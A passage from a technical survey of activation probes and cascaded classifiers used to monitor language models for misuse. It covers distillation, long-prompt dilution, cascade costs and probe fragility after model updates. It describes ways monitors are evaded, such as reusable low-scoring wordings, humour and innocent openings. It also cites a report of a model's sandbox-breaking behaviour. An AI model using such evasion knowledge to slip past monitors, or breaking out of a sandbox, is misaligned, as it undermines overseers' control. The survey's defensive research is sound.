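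A developer can estimate the highest agreement a probe can reach with the check by running the check twice on a sample of cases. If the two runs agree on 82 percent of cases and all cases are equally noisy, each run gives the more likely verdict 90 percent of the time, so no probe can agree with a single run more often than that. A probe with 88 percent fidelity would then be close to the best possible. Without the second run, the developer could mistakenly attribute all of the remaining 12 percent to errors by the probe.

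Averaging removes only errors that are unrelated to anything the probe can read. If a judge tends to accept confident prose, the probe can learn the same bias.

Lechner and colleagues show that wrong verdicts can cause more mistakes when a model learns through debate than wrong labels do in ordinary learning. The learner proposes an answer, produces a debate about it, and finds out only whether the debate proved the answer. For any $d > 1$, they construct problems on which the best deterministic learner makes $d$ mistakes if every verdict is sound. If $k$ verdicts are wrong, every learner makes at least a constant times $dk$ mistakes. In ordinary learning from labels, the number of mistakes can stay close to $k$ when $k$ is large.

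A distilled probe is closer to the ordinary case because it gets a verdict for each training example directly. The result matters more for whatever supplies the labels. If a judge is wrong 2 percent of the time, debaters trained under it could be wrong far more often, and a probe may later learn from their debates.

### Blind spots in the labels

Semantic entropy misses mistakes that a model repeats in every sample, so a probe that predicts it accurately misses them too. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) measured how common such mistakes are in *From Tokens to Semantics*. They sampled answers from four models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, on seven sets of questions. The share of wrongly answered questions for which all the sampled answers fell into one group ranged from 39 percent on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99 percent on questions about invented financial texts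 with similar names and figures.

On the financial texts, semantic entropy caught GPT-5.4's false answers with an AUROC of 0.492, so it was useless.

Part of this blind spot comes from how the answers were grouped. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers whose numerical representations were similar enough, instead of testing for entailment, so two answers that differ by one digit can easily end up in the same group. A related score that uses the degree of similarity without forming groups reached 0.750 on the same financial texts, so the answers did differ in small ways. A developer who distils the grouped score discards that information before training the probe.

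Individual token probabilities helped with some of the remaining cases. When all the answers fell into one group, a score based on token uncertainty was typically higher for false answers than for true ones on six of the seven sets. But between 21 and 56 percent of the false answers scored below the median for true ones, so some mistakes were both consistent and confident.

Hidden states can contain information about such mistakes even when the labels do not. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 open models a list of eight names, each paired with an action word, followed by random text and a question about one of the names. They trained a linear probe to read the correct word from the model's hidden state. In the 14 models that made enough mistakes to analyse, the probe found the correct word for about 32 percent of the questions the models got wrong, compared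 with 12.5 percent by chance.

Ravulapalli and colleagues then treated disagreement between the probe and the model's answer as a sign of error. This detected errors with an AUROC 0.065 higher than measuring consistency across 16 samples. The gain over using the entropy of the model's output probabilities was only 0.025, which could be chance. The probe could outperform the consistency check because it was trained on the correct words. Training it on the consistency of the 16 samples instead would not have rewarded it for finding the right word when the model consistently made the same mistake.

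### Shortcuts

A probe can reproduce the check's verdicts by detecting a feature that merely correlates with them, as the yes-no questions in BioASQ probably allowed. Pawar and colleagues found that response length may be another such feature in their own detectors. On SQuAD, where the right answer is a short extract from a passage, length was the strongest sign of a false answer. A detector that relies on length would be of little use where good answers are long.

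Testing a probe on data similar to its training data can't expose a shortcut, because the shortcut works there too. A better test changes only what the probe is supposed to respond to. Ravulapalli and colleagues kept each list of names and words unchanged and asked about each of the eight names in turn. A probe that picked the most recent word, or any word it had seen, would be right one time in eight. Their probe beat that rate by an average of 37 percentage points, and beat it on 15 of the 16 models. The exception was the smallest model, Pythia-410M, where the probe had also found nothing useful in the wrong answers.

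The same idea would work for distilled probes. To test a probe that imitates a debate, researchers could plant a subtle error in a sound solution without changing its length or style, then check whether the probe's score changes when the debate's verdict does.

### From short prompts to long ones

Even a probe that has learned the right thing can fail when the inputs change. Kramár and colleagues tested this most thoroughly, with their cyberattack probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on short prompts and conversations of several turns. In testing, they added attacks disguised in various ways and prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens, which they made by surrounding a request with computer code. The labels came from experts and from how the researchers built the data, so the probes' failures don't come from a teacher's mistakes.

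Their attention probe first passes each hidden state $x_j$ through a small neural network, which gives $y_j$. It then computes a weighted average over all $n$ tokens, once for each of $H$ heads:

$$f_{\text{attention}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{q_h \cdot y_j}\,(v_h \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{q_h \cdot y_j}}$$

The vector $v_h$ scores each token, and $q_h$ determines how much weight that score gets in the average. Suppose that, in a single head, 20 harmful tokens score 6, all the others score −4, and each harmful token gets about 400 times the weight of a harmless one. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the harmful tokens carry 89 percent of the weight, and the result is 4.9. In a prompt of a million tokens, they carry 0.8 percent, and the result is −3.9. The harmless tokens now outweigh the harmful ones, even though the probe still scores every token correctly.

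The *MultiMax* probe replaces the average with the highest score for each head:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{j}\,(v_h \cdot y_j)$$

Extra harmless text can't dilute a high token score, but each additional token is another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores too high, a prompt of 1,000 tokens raises a false alarm 0.1 percent of the time and a prompt of a million tokens 63 percent of the time.

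A third design computes the attention average inside a sliding window of ten tokens and takes the highest result:

$$f_{\text{rolling}} = \max_{t}\; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}, \qquad \alpha_j \propto e^{q \cdot y_j}$$

This formula is for one head, and the probe uses ten. Like the earlier average over neighbouring tokens, it guards against dilution and stray words.

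The table gives error rates in percent, with each probe's threshold set on short prompts. The rewritten attacks are short requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro turned into stories.

| Monitor | False alarms, long prompts | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Missed, several turns | Missed, known jailbreaks | Missed, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
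| Linear, moving average | 13.6 | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 14.2 |
| Attention | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
| MultiMax | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 5.2 | 44.8 |
| Rolling attention | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 |

The plain attention probe missed 88 percent of the long attacks and raised no false alarms on long prompts. This is the opposite of the problem Kramár and colleagues describe, in which attention probes raise too many alarms on long inputs. Dilution would explain the missed attacks.

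The rolling probe caught 97 percent of the long attacks without having trained on any. The information must therefore have been in the hidden states, and the simpler probes lost it when they combined the token scores. This helps developers, because changing the pooling rule takes far less compute than training on long prompts.

Pooling did not solve the other shifts. The rolling probe missed 26 percent of attacks spread over several turns, about twice as many as the Gemini judge, even though the probe's training data included such conversations. It also missed twice as many rewritten attacks as the judge. The moving-average probe did much better on both, but it also flagged 75 percent of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, so it had mostly become too prone to flagging. Error rates at a fixed threshold don't show whether a probe ranks cases badly or its scores have all drifted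 upwards. An AUROC for each type of input would help distinguish the two, and drift is easier to fix.

Kramár and colleagues also let AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the better versions, search through about 2,500 probe designs. It arrived at a design similar to MultiMax by itself. The resulting probe missed 28 percent of rewritten attacks, fewer than the rolling probe, but 32 percent of attacks over several turns, which was more. The overall difference was too small to say which probe is better. Passing uncertain cases to a language model reduced the errors further, at a small fraction of the judge's cost.

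### Probes that held up on new inputs

Some probes keep working on new inputs without further training. Kossen and colleagues' semantic entropy probes worked on new sets of questions. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested probes on six models after changing the vocabulary, the kind of distracting text, or the amount of it. Under each change, the probe's warning score still had a higher AUROC than the model's own confidence on all six models, by an average of 0.10. When they made two changes at once, the probe did better on five of the six.

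These shifts were milder than Gemini's. The task stayed the same, and the probe always read a single position at the end of the question, so a longer input could not dilute its score. The comparison is also relative, so a probe can still outperform the model's confidence when both get worse.

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) reports a partial success on a harder change. OpenVLA is a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut its success rate in simulated tasks from 57 to 17 percent. The researchers trained a linear probe that recognised the last moments before a failure with an AUROC of 0.972. When they shifted the image instead of covering part of it, the same probe's AUROC fell to 0.689.

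The higher figure probably overstates the probe's performance, because the training and test runs began from the same starting positions. The probe could have learned how far along a familiar task the robot was. The lower figure is still well above chance, so the probe had learned to do more than recognise a black rectangle, though it may partly be responding to damaged images in general.

Mahato and Ren set the warning threshold so that the probe's score would exceed it at 5 percent of the moments in undisturbed runs. The probe then raised an average of 3.3 separate warnings per undisturbed run, which is too many for an operator who has to stop the robot at each one.

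## Running the expensive check only on doubtful cases

A second monitor could check each of the robot probe's warnings before the operator has to act. In a *cascade*, the probe scores every case and the expensive check runs only on cases with doubtful scores. A false alarm from the probe then uses some computation instead of interrupting anyone, so the developer can set the probe's threshold much lower than if it worked alone.

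### Two decision rules

The simplest cascade has one threshold, $\tau$. If $p$ is the probe's score and $E$ is the expensive check's verdict (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), the system's verdict is

$$V = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p \le \tau \\ E & \text{if } p > \tau \end{cases}$$

Cunningham and colleagues used this rule in their 2025 study. Only the expensive check can raise an alarm. A rule with two thresholds, which Kramár and colleagues used for Gemini, lets the probe settle clear cases in both directions:

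$$V = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p \le \tau_1 \\ E & \text{if } \tau_1 < p < \tau_2 \\ 1 & \text{if } p \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.95, a conversation that scores 0.03 passes, one that scores 0.4 goes to the check, and one that scores 0.98 raises an alarm at once. Very few ordinary conversations score above 0.95, so the upper threshold saves little computation. It matters more for accuracy, which improves or worsens depending on whether the probe's highest scores are more or less reliable than the check's verdicts.

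### The cost of a cascade

Suppose the probe costs $c_1$ per conversation, the check costs $c_2$, and the system escalates a fraction $f$ of conversations to the check. For $N$ conversations, the probe costs $N c_1$ and the check costs $f N c_2$. Dividing the total by $N$ gives the average cost:

$$C = c_1 + f\,c_2$$

Take a probe that costs 0.1 percent of the main model's computation and a check that costs 25 percent, which is roughly what Cunningham and colleagues give for Claude 3.5 Haiku screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If 5.5 percent of traffic goes to the check, then

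$$C = 0.1 + 0.055 \times 25 \approx 1.5 \text{ percent}$$

Running the check on everything would cost about 17 times as much as using a probe to decide which cases need it. Nearly all of the remaining cost comes from the check, so halving the share of cases escalated to it would save about 0.7 percentage points, while a free probe would save only 0.1. Replacing the probe with a small language model that costs a third as much as the check would raise the total to 9.7 percent.

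The formula assumes that escalated conversations have average length. The overhead also depends on who the users are. If 30 percent of a biology company's conversations went to the check, its overhead would be 7.6 percent. Those users would also wait longer for their answers, because the check can start only after the probe produces a score.

### Harmful cases that the probe clears

With one threshold, a harmful case must get past both stages to raise an alarm. If the probe escalates a share $d_1$ of harmful cases and the check catches a share $d_2$ of those, the cascade catches

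$$D = d_1 d_2 \le d_1$$

A probe that misses 5 percent of harmful cases therefore limits the cascade to catching 95 percent, however good the check is. If the check alone would catch 90 percent, the cascade catches between 85 and 90 percent. It catches 85 percent if the check would have caught every case the probe missed, and 90 percent if the check would have caught none of them.

With two thresholds, the system can still catch at most 95 percent, because cases below $\tau_1$ never reach the check. But it can now catch more than the 90 percent that the check catches alone, because the probe can flag some cases that the check would miss.

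The relevant miss rate here is the one at the threshold for escalating a case to the expensive check. The rolling probe for Gemini missed 42 percent of rewritten attacks at the threshold for raising an alarm by itself. With a lower threshold for escalation, it would miss fewer of them, but the check would run more often.

In a cascade, a false positive from the probe adds one run of the check, whereas a false negative can leave a high-stakes message unchecked. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe rated a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes because of the word "emergency". They also found that humour could lower the score of a high-stakes message, as could an innocent opening, such as asking for a Barcelona itinerary before asking for advice on harassing people. If the score falls below the threshold, the message goes unchecked unless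 it is in a sample of cleared cases that the developer also checks.

A miss rate of 5 percent is an average over the attacks in a test set, but an attacker who finds one wording that keeps the monitor's score low can keep reusing it. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a cascade may be open to new attacks for this reason.

### Why a cascade can beat the check alone

A cascade can be both cheaper and more accurate than running the expensive check on every case. Suppose the check catches 90 percent of harmful cases at a threshold that flags 1 percent of harmless ones, and 96 percent at a threshold that flags 5 percent. A probe runs first and passes 99 percent of harmful cases and 10 percent of harmless ones to the check.

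| System | Harmful cases caught | False alarms on harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| Check alone, strict threshold | 90% | 1% |
| Check alone, loose threshold | 96% | 5% |
| Probe, then loose check, independent errors | 95% | 0.5% |
| Probe, then loose check, same errors | 96% | 5% |

If the probe's errors are independent of the check's, the probe removes nine tenths of the check's false alarms and only a hundredth of its correct ones. The cascade then catches more harmful cases than the strict check and raises half as many false alarms. If the probe escalates every harmless case that the check would wrongly flag, the cascade saves computation but is no more accurate than the check alone.

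A developer who wants to replace the expensive check needs a probe that copies it closely. When the probe only screens cases before the check, a less faithful one can be more useful, provided it rarely clears a harmful case. A perfect copy would add no information to the check's result.

In practice, two monitors' errors are partly correlated. Cunningham and colleagues tested cascades in which the second stage was a classifier as large as the main model. Putting the moving-average probe or the single retrained layer first cut compute by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss of performance. At some settings the cascade did slightly better than the large classifier alone, even though it used the probe's score only for routing. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the two monitors making different errors.

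*Constitutional Classifiers++*, from the same group at Anthropic, looked at the errors more directly. On attempted attacks, the ranking from the classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 correlated less with the probe's ranking than with a smaller classifier's. Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's also reduced successful attacks substantially, while averaging the two classifiers' scores helped only modestly. The probe must therefore have contributed useful information, not just noise, even though it was itself distilled from a classifier.

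The two stages probably share more errors on harmless science, where alarming biological terms misled a fine-tuned language model about as much as the probes. A second stage that reacts to the same words would correct fewer of the probe's mistakes there.

### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues built their cascade around the probe's median score. They ranked all test cases by score and sent the $k$ percent closest to the median to a language model. For $k = 20$, these are the cases between the 40th and 60th percentiles. The final score for those cases was the average of the two monitors' scores:

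$$s_{\text{final}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(s_{\text{probe}} + s_{\text{check}})$$

All other cases kept the probe's score. The researchers preferred the median to a fixed score of 0.5 because the probe was poorly calibrated and tended to underestimate the stakes. They also tried sending the cases with the highest or lowest scores to the expensive check, and replacing the probe's score with the check's score instead of averaging the two, but these alternatives worked less consistently.

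When the second stage was a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, sending it 40 percent of cases gave the same mean AUROC as running it alone on every case. More generally, the cascade matched fine-tuned monitors with a third to a half of the computation. Even a fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, which performed worse than the probe on its own, improved the results when combined with it. No cascade exceeded the best score of the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, though some came close with much less computation.

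The median rule would not work on ordinary traffic. Half of the cases in each test set were high-stakes, so the median lay near the boundary between the two groups. If only one conversation in 10,000 is high-stakes, the median conversation is ordinary, so the rule would send ordinary conversations to the language model and leave the highest-scoring ones unchecked. A developer would need to centre the escalated band on the boundary or use a single threshold. The savings were modest partly because the test sets were balanced, whereas real traffic contains far more cases that a probe can safely clear.

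In a summary of the study, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that adding 32 labelled examples from deployment raised the probe's mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97. They did not give the fine-tuned language models the same extra examples, so those models might have improved too.

Half of the added examples were high-stakes. If one in 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, finding 16 by random sampling would require checking about 160,000. A cascade makes this easier because the expensive check labels every escalated case, which can then become a training example. These examples would be a biased sample, though, because they would leave out any harmful cases that the probe did not escalate.

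### Requests for cyberattacks on Gemini

In the Gemini cascade, Kramár and colleagues ran their rolling attention probe before a prompted Gemini model. They started with a symmetric band around the probe's alarm threshold, then let the lower and upper thresholds vary separately. Separate thresholds suit their scoring, which weights false alarms on ordinary traffic more heavily.

On that weighted measure, the probe alone had an error of 2.64 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone had 2.04 percent. Sending about 8 percent of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either. Sending more raised the error, presumably because Flash's answer then replaced the probe's on cases where the probe was confident and usually right.

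Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can outperform Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. By the cost formula, sending 8 percent of prompts to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them, if those prompts were of average length. So either the reported figure comes from a setting that sends only about 2 percent of prompts to Flash, or the prompts sent were shorter than average.

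Using the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second stage gave higher errors than using Flash at every level of cost, even though the comparison treated Pro's reasoning tokens as free. As a judge, Pro raised fewer false alarms than Flash but missed 16 percent of short attacks, compared with 9 percent for Flash.

The evidence that the cascade improves accuracy is weaker than the evidence that it saves money. The error bars overlap at most settings, and the researchers chose the best settings using the test results. They consider this harmless because they varied only one quantity, but it makes the lowest error look slightly lower than it would be on new prompts. They also found that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the monitor.

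### Anthropic's production system

Cunningham and colleagues designed the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the probe's score passes the threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines both monitors' scores before the sigmoid:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

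If the probe gives an exchange 2 and the classifier gives it −4, the combined score is −0.7, so the classifier outweighs the probe. If the classifier gives it −2 instead, the combined score is 0.2, and the probe outweighs the classifier. Because the probe still affects the verdict after escalation, its tendency to flag harmless science can lead to refusals.

The team ran the system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, which records verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05 percent. Out of a million exchanges, about 55,000 would go to the classifier and 500 would be refused. Refusing everything the probe escalated would block about 110 times as many exchanges.

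The table compares this system with three predecessors. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computation (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation, separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
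| One classifier for whole exchanges | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The probe system uses about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. The cascade accounts for part of this reduction, but the newer large classifier by itself also used a third of the computation of the old one.

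The formula for total compute explains most of the difference between the two cascades. In the older one, the small classifier used a third as much compute as the large one and escalated about 10 percent of traffic, so the total was $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ of the large classifier's compute. The newer one uses a probe that needs almost no extra compute and escalates 5.5 percent of traffic, so its total is about 0.055, or an eighth of the older cascade's. This agrees with the reported figures.

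The gain in robustness is less certain. If testers found vulnerabilities at the same rate as in the older cascade, 198,000 attempts would yield 1.7 on average, and one or none about half the time. The questions, the rewards for testers and the protected models also differed between some of the tests. So the probe system may be no harder to break than the older cascade, but matching it with an eighth of the compute would be a good result. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the probe system, and none found one method that drew detailed answers to all eight questions.

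The refusal rate is also slightly higher than the older cascade's. *Constitutional Classifiers++* emphasises the fall from 0.38 percent, but that was the rate for Anthropic's first published classifiers, which are not in the table.

### Safeguards in use in late 2026

Anthropic has since used a similar design for cybersecurity. SC Media, citing the system card of Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, reports that the model's safeguards first screen its internal activations for signs of misuse, and a classifier then makes the final decision on flagged traffic. The system either blocks a flagged request or passes it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so some users whose requests are wrongly flagged get a weaker answer instead of a refusal.

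False alarms have remained a problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, explains that the company chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks, and that the classifiers would still block some harmless work. These classifiers nevertheless produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's classifiers had at launch. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), published in November, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic describes as equally strong. The later Fable models probably keep the two-stage design.

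Besides probes, Anthropic uses a monitor in which Claude assesses its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a short instruction that the system adds after each of Claude's replies to prompt this assessment. Claude answers in a few tokens with the type of harm, a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little computation because the system reuses the stored results of processing the conversation.

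On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. These figures measure agreement with that classifier. If the classifier checked only the conversations that self-assessment flagged, it would miss 22 percent of those it now flags. Anthropic instead uses self-assessment as an additional layer, and Zhang and colleagues report that since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

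The public evidence on other companies is older. Google was using probes for Gemini by January 2026, but Kramár and colleagues present their cascade as an experiment, so it is unclear whether the deployed probes pass doubtful prompts to a second model. OpenAI's 2025 systems, as Cunningham and colleagues describe them, start with a fast classifier that only decides whether a conversation concerns a high-risk topic such as biology. If it does, a second classifier that uses more compute examines the conversation. Recognising a topic is easier than recognising an attack, so the first stage should miss fewer attacks, but it sends every harmless biology question to the second classifier.

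## When the monitored model changes

A probe in a cascade is trained on the hidden states of one version of one model. Developers release new versions, train existing ones further and compress them to save computation. Each of these changes can shift the hidden states that a given sentence produces, while the probe's weights and threshold stay the same. A classifier that reads text doesn't have this problem, because it receives the same tokens for a given sentence whichever model wrote it.

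### A shift that AUROC cannot show

Suppose a probe's scores before the sigmoid follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless prompts and on 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1 percent of the harmless prompts. The table shows what happens if an update adds the same amount to every score.

| Change in every score | AUROC | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught |
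|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 1.0% | 75% |
| +1 | 0.983 | 9.2% | 95% |
| −1 | 0.983 | 0.04% | 37% |

A uniform shift keeps the scores in the same order, so AUROC stays at 0.983. But on a million harmless prompts, the upward shift raises false alarms from 10,000 to about 92,000. A monitor that flags far too much *fails closed*. Letting too much through, or *failing open*, is harder to notice because the first sign is a drop in false alarms, which looks like an improvement.

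An update can also bring the harmful and harmless scores closer together. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) uses constructed scores to show that this problem needs a different repair from a shift in the scores. A new threshold recovered most of the accuracy lost to a shift, but less than half of the accuracy lost when the scores moved closer together.

### Updates that damage the ranking

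Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested how well fixed linear probes rank cases after an update to Gemma-2-2B or Qwen2.5-7B. The probes were meant to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and unsafe prompts among harmless ones with similar wording. Their labels came from existing data sets and templates rather than an expensive check, but a distilled probe depends on the model's hidden states in the same way.

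Some of the twelve updates quantised the model, which means storing its weights, and sometimes its activations, with fewer bits. The others fine-tuned it with LoRA adapters to follow general instructions, refuse unsafe requests or remove personal information. Developers can keep these adapters separate or merge them into the weights, and QLoRA trains them on a model already compressed to 4 bits. In the table, a "big drop" is a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05.

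| Update | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, 8-bit or 4-bit | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation, other weight-only methods | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The table summarises 2,520 results, but these come from only two models, with six layers and five versions of each probe. Some results also nearly repeat others, because merging an adapter produces almost the same model as keeping it separate. The percentages are therefore less precise than they would be with 2,520 independent results, although the gap between quantisation and fine-tuning is too wide to be explained by this imprecision.

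The extra damage from QLoRA is less certain. Duan's QLoRA updates all taught refusals, while the LoRA updates covered three subjects, so the training data may explain the extra damage. Bakker and Louizos used the same refusal data for both methods and found neither consistently worse.

A probe that still works after quantisation doesn't guarantee that the model is still safe. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* cites an experiment by Kadadekar in which 4-bit quantisation cut refusals by 12 to 68 percentage points while output quality held up.

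Some probes were much more fragile than others. Across all the updates, probes for personal information had big drops in 57 percent of results, compared with 36 percent for harmful requests, 21 percent for high-stakes situations and 8 percent for unsafe prompts with harmless lookalikes. Two of the seven fine-tunes had directly changed how the model handles personal information, which may partly explain the 57 percent figure.

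The last figure may not apply elsewhere. On the same data set and with one of the same models, Bakker and Louizos measured average falls of 0.05 to 0.08 after refusal training, whereas the median fall in Duan's repair experiment was at most 0.01. A few layers with large falls raise an average more than a median, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to.

### A probe pointing the wrong way

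If a probe's AUROC falls after the model is updated, the model may no longer represent the property, or may represent it along a different direction. Duan's evidence favours the second explanation. In a check on 42 cases, new probes trained on the updated hidden states recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost AUROC.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe prompts on four base models. The study then applied them to versions later trained to chat and to reasoning models that DeepSeek had made by further training the same base models. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

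A simple calculation shows why such a large turn can do so little harm. If the two groups of scores follow equal bell curves whose centres are $d$ standard deviations apart, and the direction turns by an angle $\theta$, the old probe keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. If a new probe would reach an AUROC of 0.93, the old one would reach 0.89 after a turn of 35 degrees. The probes on the reasoning models did better than this formula predicts, probably because part of the turn was into directions that don't affect their scores. The size of the angle did not predict the change in AUROC, so measuring the angle can't replace testing the probe.

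Surprisingly, such heavy retraining did less damage than Duan's small adapters. This may be because Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens and chose the best layer for each model, while Duan read a single token at six fixed depths. Probes that read the model's reply may also be more fragile than either study suggests. In twelve comparisons by Duan, they lost 0.082 AUROC, while probes that read the prompt lost 0.030.

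### Predicting and repairing the damage

Duan also trained a predictor of the loss in AUROC, using facts available before testing the updated model, such as the kind of update, the layer and how far apart the two classes were. For kinds of update it had not seen, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual losses, against 0.58 for the best table of past averages. That test is easier than it sounds because when merged adapters were the unseen kind, the training data still contained the same adapters in separate form. For an unseen model, the correlations were 0.67 for the predictor and 0.64 for the table. The predictor could help a developer with dozens of probes decide which to test first.

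To repair a probe without labels, Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new models and fitted a matrix $A$ that maps the new hidden states back to the old ones. The repaired probe computes

$$w \cdot (A h_{\text{new}}) + b = (A^{\top} w) \cdot h_{\text{new}} + b$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe with new weights, so the repair adds no computation once the weights are set. It worked in all 111 cases that needed it, where success meant recovering at least half of the lost AUROC. Typical results were much better. For harmful requests, the repaired probes reached an AUROC of 0.954 to 0.958, slightly above the original 0.951.

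Retraining takes more work, and the amount depends on which check the monitor was distilled from. A safety classifier's verdict on a stored conversation remains valid after the update, so the developer only has to recompute the hidden states. Semantic entropy is calculated from the monitored model's own answers, so the developer has to sample ten new answers to every question from the new model.

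Bakker and Louizos tried to make probes less sensitive to updates in the first place. Instead of the raw hidden state $h$, their probe reads its angle to the stored state $a_i$ of each of several hundred example texts, called anchors:

$$r_i = \arccos\frac{h \cdot a_i}{\lVert h \rVert\, \lVert a_i \rVert}$$

After refusal training, probes that combined six layers in this way lost 0.001 to 0.042 of AUROC, while ordinary single-layer probes lost 0.048 to 0.098. The anchors may not explain the smaller losses, because single-layer probes with anchors did worse than ordinary ones on the larger model. An ordinary probe on all six layers would have been a useful control.

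Unlike an ordinary probe, a probe that uses anchors can be moved to a completely different model, because the number of anchors stays the same when the size of the hidden state changes. Bakker and Louizos did this with their probes distilled from Llama Guard, using no labels from the new model. The average AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.864 on BeaverTails and from 0.875 to 0.836 on Toxic-chat. On three newer models from other families, it ranged from 0.575 to 0.876, with large uncertainty on BeaverTails because those models gave few unsafe replies. A moved probe may be a reasonable stopgap, but it needs testing on each new model.

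### A fixed threshold after an update

These studies mostly measured ranking. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, instead set each probe's threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts and checked how many it flagged after a model update. They tested 16 pairs of public models, two of them also on a second data set, which gave 18 results. The table shows five.

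| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat version | 17.4 | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat version | 6.8 | 41%, 68% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, base versions | 3.2 | 42%, 57% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |
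| Tulu-3-8B, last training step | 0.9 | 83%, 81% | 0.987, 0.987 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. AUROC changed by no more than 0.006 in any of the 18 results, and every probe would have met Duan's criteria.

Shire and Kim count an update as damaging if it at least doubles or halves the false-positive rate. By that standard, eight of the nine results in their first group failed closed. Most of these updates turned a base model into a chat model. The researchers gave both versions plain text without the usual chat format, which is not how a company would normally run them.

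The second group is closer to routine practice. Two of its nine updates failed closed and one failed open. The two that failed closed also changed the text surrounding the user's prompt, so the new weights may not be the only cause. In four later training steps on models that could already chat, the rate stayed between 0.78 and 1.06 times its old value.

The subject of the training also matters. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25 steps on safety data, and at the worst layer the probe's false-positive rate rose to 21 times its target. The same amount of training on general instructions raised it to 1.6 times the target. Each figure comes from a single training run, but safety training may move harmless prompts towards the side that the probe treats as harmful, which would explain the difference.

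### Three alarms for a damaging update

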